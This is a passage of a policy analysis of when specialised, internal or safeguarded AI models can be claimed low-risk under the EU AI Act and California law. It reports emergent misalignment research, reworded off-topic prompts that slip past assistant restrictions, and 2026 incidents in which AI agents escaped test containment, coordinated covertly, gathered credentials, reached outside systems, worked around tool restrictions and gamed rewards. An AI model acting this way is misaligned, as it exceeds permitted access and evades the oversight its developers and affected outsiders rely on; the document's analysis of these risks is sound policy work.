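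Counting the questions a model loses and gains is more informative than comparing average accuracy, because gains can hide losses. Suppose a model's accuracy on a test with four options per question falls from 70% to 65%. It may have lost the right answer on 12% of the questions and gained it on 7%. Some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate that share as (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (options − 1) × (1 − accuracy after), which here is 0.3 ÷ 3 × 0.35, or 3.5% of the questions. The model would then have forgotten the answers to about 8.5% of the questions, far too few to make a general model narrow.

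Tests can overstate how much a specialised model has forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found that a coding model asked about an American president might answer and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including sample answers in the prompt reduced the problem. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a more severe case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. After they trained a Qwen coding model further on code, it answered every question with code. They got answers they could assess by placing the questions inside the code of a small web application. A provider that asked only ordinary questions might have concluded that the model could do nothing except program.

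Other experiments also found little loss. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting when clinical models took general tests in German, and small gains in several cases. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), every model's average score across 13 tasks stayed within one percentage point of its starting value, but the new training material was recent text, not specialist material.

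Fine-tuning gives similar results. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow data sets, then tested their knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. Averaged over the data sets, six models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores, and the other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) warns that the training method alone does not predict how much a model will forget. It recommends testing the model before and after fine-tuning, for example on all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects.

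Instructing a model to stick to one task doesn't remove its other capabilities, and the restriction is often weak. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants on 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). On average, the assistants failed to turn away 12% of plainly off-topic questions. That rose to 71% when the researchers reworded the questions to look like part of the assistant's job. Llama-3.3 70B refused only 4% of the disguised questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of them, but it also turned away about a quarter of legitimate requests. Newer models may do better, but such a test would still measure how well the restriction holds, and a model that passed would be as general as before. The same is true of tests of safeguards around a general model.

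### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told some users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to innocent questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

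In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. They found the effect in about half of answers from the newer GPT-4.1 and almost never in weaker models. The effect also appeared after training on number sequences with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

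Follow-up work has confirmed the effect and made its size less certain:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original rate was 6%, not 20%, on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. It traces the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.
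- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.
- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses it, and most of that apparent recovery vanished once they controlled for the length of the answers.

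Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, left out items from the field of the training data, and reported the change on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The low figure may partly reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero. Deception rose in every model, while help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least.

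Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, yet scored 0.18 for increased discrimination on the broader test. A provider that reports no misaligned answers to a handful of questions has therefore given very little evidence that its model's risk is narrow.

A company that specialises a model on accurate, well-meant examples probably will not cause emergent misalignment, given the results for the control models. But ordinary training can still weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusal rates on harmful requests fell to 61–66% after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a harmless set of general instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved safety in one family of models and reduced it in three others. Refusal tests alone cannot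 rule out emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can also keep a model general and try to leave out only the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of them, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on questions about dual-use biology when they could not compare the possible answers.

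O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their original training. Filtering was much less effective when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt, because the models could read and use it. Filtering therefore gives little protection in a product that can search for documents.

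Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute.

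Later tests cast doubt on how long a filtered model stays ignorant once other people can train it. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after training on 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argued that the absence of information at release does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

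These results are not directly comparable, because predicting medical text is easier than answering expert questions. All the models were also much smaller than those that compute thresholds target. By the architecture formula, each Deep Ignorance model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Filtering is good evidence that a closed model without search tools lacks a body of knowledge, if tests confirm it. For a model with published weights, a provider would also have to show how much retraining would restore the knowledge.

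The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter because a developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what a programmer needs.

### When the specialty is the danger

A model specialised for a narrow market can keep the hazards of the general model it is based on. In OpenAI's internal risk framework, "High" marks a level of ability that could meaningfully enable serious harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, in September 2025, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.

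Its cyber ability then grew with each release. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cybersecurity but expected its models to reach that level soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as significantly stronger at cybersecurity, though still below High. GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in February 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to do so for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also rates the model High for biology.

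A provider could not claim narrow risk by proving that its model only writes code. Cyber offence is one of the Code of Practice's four risks, and finding and fixing software flaws takes much the same skill as exploiting them.

Biological sequence models are narrower still. They are trained on strings of DNA letters or protein building blocks, and can predict the effect of a mutation or propose new sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The architecture formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model ESM3. Both are well below 10^25. Even above that figure, they would probably be outside the EU definition, like the chess and weather models in the Commission's examples.

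In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses could become treatments for resistant infections, but the same kind of model might help a skilled person alter a virus that infects people. For that reason, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. These models help a novice much less than a chatbot would, because using their output takes laboratory skill and equipment.

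President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much compute and ESM3 about 11 times. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AI laws of the EU, California and New York have no comparable lower threshold.

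The lower threshold reflected the fact that a narrow model can be dangerous even with little training compute. But it would have covered both a model that designs only industrial enzymes and one trained on human viruses. For biological models, the training data and the results of tests on hazardous sequences are better indicators of risk than the FLOP count.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

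Many specialised models come from a company that adapts someone else's general model. The European Commission uses its one-third rule to judge whether the adaptation changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly enough to make that company the provider.

Suppose a company licenses a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission classes as having systemic risk, and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to turn it into a legal assistant. That is about 7% of the original compute, below the one-third threshold, so the company does not become the model's provider. It may still have duties as the provider of the legal assistant, which is an AI system.

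The answer can change if the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it:

| Situation | Line for the modification | Does 2 × 10^24 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the original took 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No |
| Figure unknown, original classed as having systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Figure unknown, original not classed as having systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes, about 60 times over |

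The last row could apply if the Commission had accepted the original provider's argument that its model was a low-risk exception. A company in that position should ask its supplier for the compute figure before starting work.

If the company had instead used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have become the provider and taken on the systemic-risk duties, but it would have had to document only its own modification. In 2025 the Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold for becoming a provider, but Cursor's extra training for Composer 2.5 well exceeded it.

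The Commission chose a relative line because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. It reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the new risks that such a large modification creates. But far less compute can change a model's behaviour. If the model in this example uses 300 billion parameters per token, 2 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Betley and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with only 6,000 examples. At an assumed 500 tokens each, training on them would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly two million times less than the company's line.

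The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a smaller modification with a large effect also counts. Alongside the work of Burden and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study that proposes identifying new models by changes in their behaviour. That would fit the rule's purpose better, but a company can measure behaviour only after modifying a model, whereas it can calculate the compute beforehand.

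### Evidence for a claim of narrow risk

A provider that says its specialised model poses only narrow risk should be able to produce the following:

1. The origin of the model: every set of weights it started from, the compute behind them, and a description of the data at each stage. If there was a general model at the start, the provider should assume that its abilities remain until tests show otherwise.
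2. Results on broad, unrelated tests before and after specialisation, question by question and corrected for guessing. The tests should include sample answers in the prompt and questions in the format of the specialty, such as code.
3. An attempt to restore the general abilities by brief retraining, with the amount of data it took. This matters most if the provider intends to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.
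4. Tests for serious harm within the specialty, such as finding and exploiting software flaws for a coding model, or proposing hazardous sequences for a biological one. Specialists in the field should run them.
5. Tests for the hazards of the original model, especially any that its developer rated as high. GPT-5-Codex kept its parent's rating for biology.
6. Refusal rates on harmful requests before and after specialisation, and separate tests of conduct on several hundred harmless questions outside the field. A second model trained on the same prompts with good answers would show whether the training data caused any change.
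7. For a model with filtered training data, tests with search tools switched on and relevant documents in the prompt.
8. For a product that relies on instructions or filters, its failure rate on disguised off-topic requests. This is evidence about the product and cannot show that the model is narrow.
9. For a company that modified another provider's model, the compute it used, the original total and the source of that figure.
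10. The date and version of the model for each result, and new results after any further training.

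## Unreleased, internal and heavily safeguarded models

A provider may concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it is contained because few people can use it and it has little access to other systems.

### The case that a contained model is low-risk

Three of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) arise mainly when somebody asks a model for help. People outside a company can't misuse a model they have no access to, so it can't teach a terrorist to make nerve gas or write propaganda for a hostile government.

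A simple calculation supports this argument. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to use AI to hurt many people, a chatbot with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such users, while a laboratory with 2,000 employees would have about a 2% chance of employing at least one such person.

The AI Act also gives it some support. Under Recital 111, thresholds could take account of "the way the model will be placed on the market" and the number of users it may affect. Annex XIII, which governs designation, presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Systemic risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model, and a model that stays in the laboratory has none.

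None of this changes the presumption. The recital describes what the Commission could consider when it revises the thresholds, and the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies whether or not a model is released. The recital also notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market, which is a reason for caution about a model that few people have examined. The argument covers only misuse by outsiders. A contained model could still do harm if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, it takes harmful actions itself, or its developer uses it to build other models.

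### Theft and misuse by insiders

An unreleased model still exists as a file of weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole the file would have the model without its filters, and the company could not recall it.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, says that by early April the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

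A stolen model becomes less dangerous as other models catch up. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of its own. Theft would therefore do the most damage in the first months after training, when a company is also most likely to be keeping the model to itself.

Keeping a model internal reduces the number of users, but it often means weaker safeguards. Employees often have more powerful access than the public. A company may let its researchers use a version without filters, retrain it or connect it to internal systems. Anthropic says that its generally released models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, while cyber evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards. It is also building controls to stop its own employees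 from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) under weaker protections.

The case for the risks of theft and malicious employees rests on reasoning, because the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 involved neither. The evidence about models' own actions is much stronger.

### What unreleased models did in 2026

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that this model had the "broadest confirmed role". OpenAI's first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as a prototype that the company never intended to release.

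OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. The main intrusion ran from about 10 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

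The design of the test contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research infrastructure, but on 20 September another research model gained limited internet access. This time monitoring caught it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these barriers, but says it cannot guarantee that the barriers will hold against more capable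 models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had left them connected. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company identified it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other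 case as severe.

The actions Anthropic reported in October were milder but happened during more ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in tasks such as web searches and filling in forms, and that in most of them the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

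### What the incidents say about containment

These events show that a model can harm outsiders even if they cannot use it. They also roughly indicate how often containment can fail. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. If 100,000 test runs each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident would be about 88%. The real runs were not independent, because a single partner had built all the tests involved. Still, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests cannot rely on a low failure rate per test to prevent incidents.

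Unreleased models may also be less safe than the versions the public eventually receives. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's publicly available models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

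The models involved in the incidents could write and run code, used tools and had some route to a network, whether or not their developers knew about it. An unreleased video generator with no tools could not have done what they did, and a weak chatbot probably could not have either, so the incidents don't show that every unreleased model is dangerous.

These cases also do not show models pursuing a plan of their own against people. Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, although its October report suggests that milder versions are not unlikely. It found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a record to make it clearer that the systems were real. OpenAI's case was more worrying, because some agents stopped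 working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group.

The harm was well below the level that California's law calls catastrophic. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the July intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found. OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has mainly the company's own account of the earlier warnings and the later response.

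### Using an internal model to build other models

A company's strongest model may write code, generate training data and run experiments for months before the public can use it. Andrš connects such internal use to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help.

A flaw in the internal model can pass into its successors. If the internal model writes bad training examples or weak safety tests, the released model may have problems that its developer doesn't notice. The systemic-risk duties cover part of this danger, because the provider must test a successor that exceeds the threshold before releasing it. They do less about the speed of research. A company whose internal model greatly accelerates research could move far ahead of what regulators and the public know, and its own reviewers might not keep up.

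By spring 2026, Anthropic was already producing new training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Anthropic does not say that AI-written work caused the backlog, but automating more of the research would put more strain on the same kind of checks.

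### When EU law covers an unreleased model

The EU's duties begin only when a provider places its model on the market. The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Article 2 of the Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development work before a model goes on the market. On a plain reading, a laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and only studies it does not have to notify the Commission.

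The European Commission treats even an unreleased model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that answers customers' emails would probably meet the first condition, and one that screens job applicants in Dublin would meet the second. A model used only for benchmark tests would meet neither.

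An internal model that writes the code for a public chatbot is harder to classify. The chatbot may depend on that code, which suggests that writing it is an essential process. But nearly all development work contributes to some future product, and if all of it counted, the research exclusion would cover almost nothing. The question matters most for distillation. A company could keep a model above the threshold in-house and use its outputs to train a smaller model that it sells, without adding the large model's training compute to the smaller one's total. Unless generating the training data counts as an essential process, the company might have no systemic-risk duties for either model.

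The Commission also treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI built its research prototype from the same run as a released model, the prototype would be a version of a model on the market, and the duties to assess and reduce risks would cover it. OpenAI has described the prototype as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether the two came from the same run. A regulator should ask whether any supposedly separate internal model shares a pre-training run with a released one.

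Lawyers disagree about how much further the law goes. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments for covering internal deployment and tests them against the research exclusions. Pistillo's organisation, Apollo Research, summarises it as arguing that the Act applies once a developer releases a system internally or someone in the EU uses its output. On that reading, a developer in California could come under the Act by giving an internal system's output to staff in Paris. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the law.

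Both sides can cite the text of the Act. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, and under recital 97 a provider that puts its own model into service inside its own system has placed the model on the market. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to outside services and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to their obligations, but the definition excludes models used solely for research before release.

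Pure research probably remains outside the Act, since recitals cannot override the articles. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, research is no longer its sole purpose, and the developer's case for exemption becomes much weaker. The two arguments for wider coverage based on putting systems into service and using their output are also weaker because those terms apply to AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models on the market.

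The dispute also affects what regulators learn. OpenAI reported the July events to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The duty to report is easier to establish here because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach. If an unreleased model caused such an incident alone, its developer might have no duty to tell the Commission, which would then lack the best evidence that the model was not low-risk.

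The Commission's AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Such an investigation could produce the first official answer on how far the research exclusion extends.

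Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call for full enforcement. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Relying on providers' declarations is most problematic for an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot test it.

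### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53 depends less on release, because it applies from the start of training. The biggest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also cover how they secure unreleased weights and review safeguards before using a model extensively within the company.

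These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The state keeps them confidential, so the public can't check them, but officials learn about models that the EU might not hear of. The statute does not define "internal use", so a company could dispute whether a safety test counts.

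The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies to unreleased models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The Hugging Face incident might qualify as deception of this kind, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived the company and did not merely get past its barriers.

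OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further than either law in one respect, because it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". It does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, unlike the company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A company that applies such a rule cannot convincingly argue that a model is low-risk just because it is unreleased.

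### Restricted access and safeguarded release

Abilities that a developer first restricts can be in a public product, behind filters, within months. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

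Mythos 5 still runs without cyber safeguards for a limited group of partners, while Fable 5 has them. A low-risk claim for Mythos 5 would depend on how carefully Anthropic chooses its partners and how well they protect their access. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the most expert testers, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. For Fable 5, the claim would depend on how well the filters hold up against a very large number of users. Neither arrangement weakens the underlying capabilities, and Anthropic could change either one without retraining.

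*Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that Anthropic may keep Mythos outside the AI Act by confining it to a closed research preview. If that is right, it is because no partner receives the model in the EU, not because there are few partners. The Commission counts a model as on the market even when a provider copies it onto just one customer's own machines, and even when it is free, if the provider supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A model is also on the EU market if a partner outside the EU builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The original developer is then the model's provider unless it clearly ruled out such use.

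| How the company uses the model | EU duties above 10^25 FLOP | California duties above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing only | Probably none, unless it is a version of a model already on the market | Incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and summaries on internal use |
| Internal work that an outside service depends on, or that affects people's rights in the EU | All the systemic-risk duties, in the Commission's view | Same as for research |
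| Access for selected partners | All the systemic-risk duties if the company supplies it in the EU commercially | A transparency report as well, unless the partners mainly develop or evaluate the model |
| General release with safeguards | All the systemic-risk duties | A transparency report as well |

In the EU, containment therefore helps a provider only while the model stays off the market, since safeguards cannot rebut the presumption.

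A company that argues its model is low-risk because it is unreleased should keep a dated record of who can use the model, which tools and networks it can reach, and who can copy its weights. The record should also show which pre-training run the model came from and whether any product or decision in the EU depends on it. If the model can act through tools, the company should also record the results of attempts to break its containment and how long monitoring took to detect them. It should review the whole record before giving the model a new tool, letting employees use it for ordinary work, or giving the first outside partner access.

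## How a provider rebuts the EU presumption of systemic risk

Once a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is on the EU market, its provider can get it out of the systemic-risk category only by persuading the European Commission that the presumption does not fit the model. Restricting access or adding safeguards does not remove it from that category. Under the Act, a rebuttal can succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission's *Article 52* page has the current text of the procedure, and section 2.3 of its 2025 guidelines explains how the Commission applies that text.

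### From the estimate to the notification

A provider must submit its notification within two weeks of estimating that training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and must explain the compute figure in it, including any approximations. Article 52 lets the provider present its arguments against the presumption "with its notification". On a strict reading, the provider must make those arguments within the same two weeks, before it has trained the model.

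The European Commission reads the rule more generously, saying in its FAQ that it may consider new information a provider sends after the notification. The provider can therefore file a forecast first and add test results when it has them.

In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers for benchmark results or forecasts and "strongly" advises them to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities. The right-hand column gives a possible reason why each item matters.

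| What the provider submits | How it bears on the claim |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results, or forecasts of them | The most direct comparison with the leading models |
| Architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples | Allow a check on the compute estimate and on where the compute went |
| Data selection and training techniques | May explain why the model is weaker, or stronger, than its compute suggests |
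| Types of input and output | Rule out some tasks altogether |
| Expected tool use and context length (how much material the model can take in at once) | Can raise a model's abilities without further training |

The forecast can come from a scaling analysis. The developer trains several small versions of the model with increasing amounts of compute, measures their scores and extends the trend to the size of the planned run.

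A provider that notifies the Commission before training starts could in principle have a decision before the systemic-risk duties begin. Those duties begin when the model meets the legal condition, which under the presumption means when its training passes 10^25 FLOP. But an early file would contain only forecasts, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a company plans to match the current leading models and needs nine months to train and release its own, more advanced models may be out by then, but the notification would still describe the company's model as being at the frontier. The company should therefore send new comparisons as the frontier moves.

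It is also unclear how much a provider must do while its model is still in training. The Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

### The two lines of argument

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose a systemic risk. This argument challenges the presumption directly, because the Act presumes from the compute figure that the model has those capabilities.

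A provider can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk, "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission accepts that such models may exist but gives no example.

The Commission rules out the argument most providers would make, that existing or planned mitigations such as filters or refusal training remove the risk. In its view, a well-protected model still poses a systemic risk, though perhaps an acceptable one. The mitigations count as evidence that the provider is meeting its duties.

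This rule makes sense because a provider exempted for its filters would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. The rule does put a provider with excellent safeguards in the same tier as one with none. But the tier only determines which duties apply, and a provider with excellent safeguards has already done much of what those duties require.

The Commission's answers to frequently asked questions also contain the test for what is left. A provider may contest the classification if the model would pose no systemic risk "even without implemented safety and security measures". The provider therefore has to imagine the model with every filter switched off and argue from what the model itself can do. Few arguments survive:

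- The model's advanced abilities are in a harmless field. A language model might match the leaders at translating poetry but do badly at science, programming and planning. This provider would need the second line only if matching the leaders at one thing were enough for high-impact capabilities.
- The model cannot produce the kind of output that the harm requires. A video generator with its filters off still cannot write a working program.
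- The model never learned the dangerous material. This is doubtful, because the Code of Practice lists the filtering of training data among its examples of safety mitigations. It would also usually address only one of the Code's four risks.

A small customer base is an even weaker argument. A serious foreseeable danger can meet the significant-impact requirement in the definition of systemic risk even if the model has few users. The number of customers is also a characteristic of the provider's business rather than of the model, and the provider can change it in a day.

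The second line of argument works best as support for the first. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and add that, even if the Commission considers one ability high-impact, that ability could not cause any of the listed harms.

### The burden and standard of proof

The provider bears the burden of proof. When it disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission assesses whether it has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". Calling the presumption into question is easier than disproving it, so the provider does not have to eliminate every doubt about its model. But "manifestly" means that the evidence must make the weakness of the presumption obvious, so a case that depends on a long dispute over which benchmarks matter is likely to fail.

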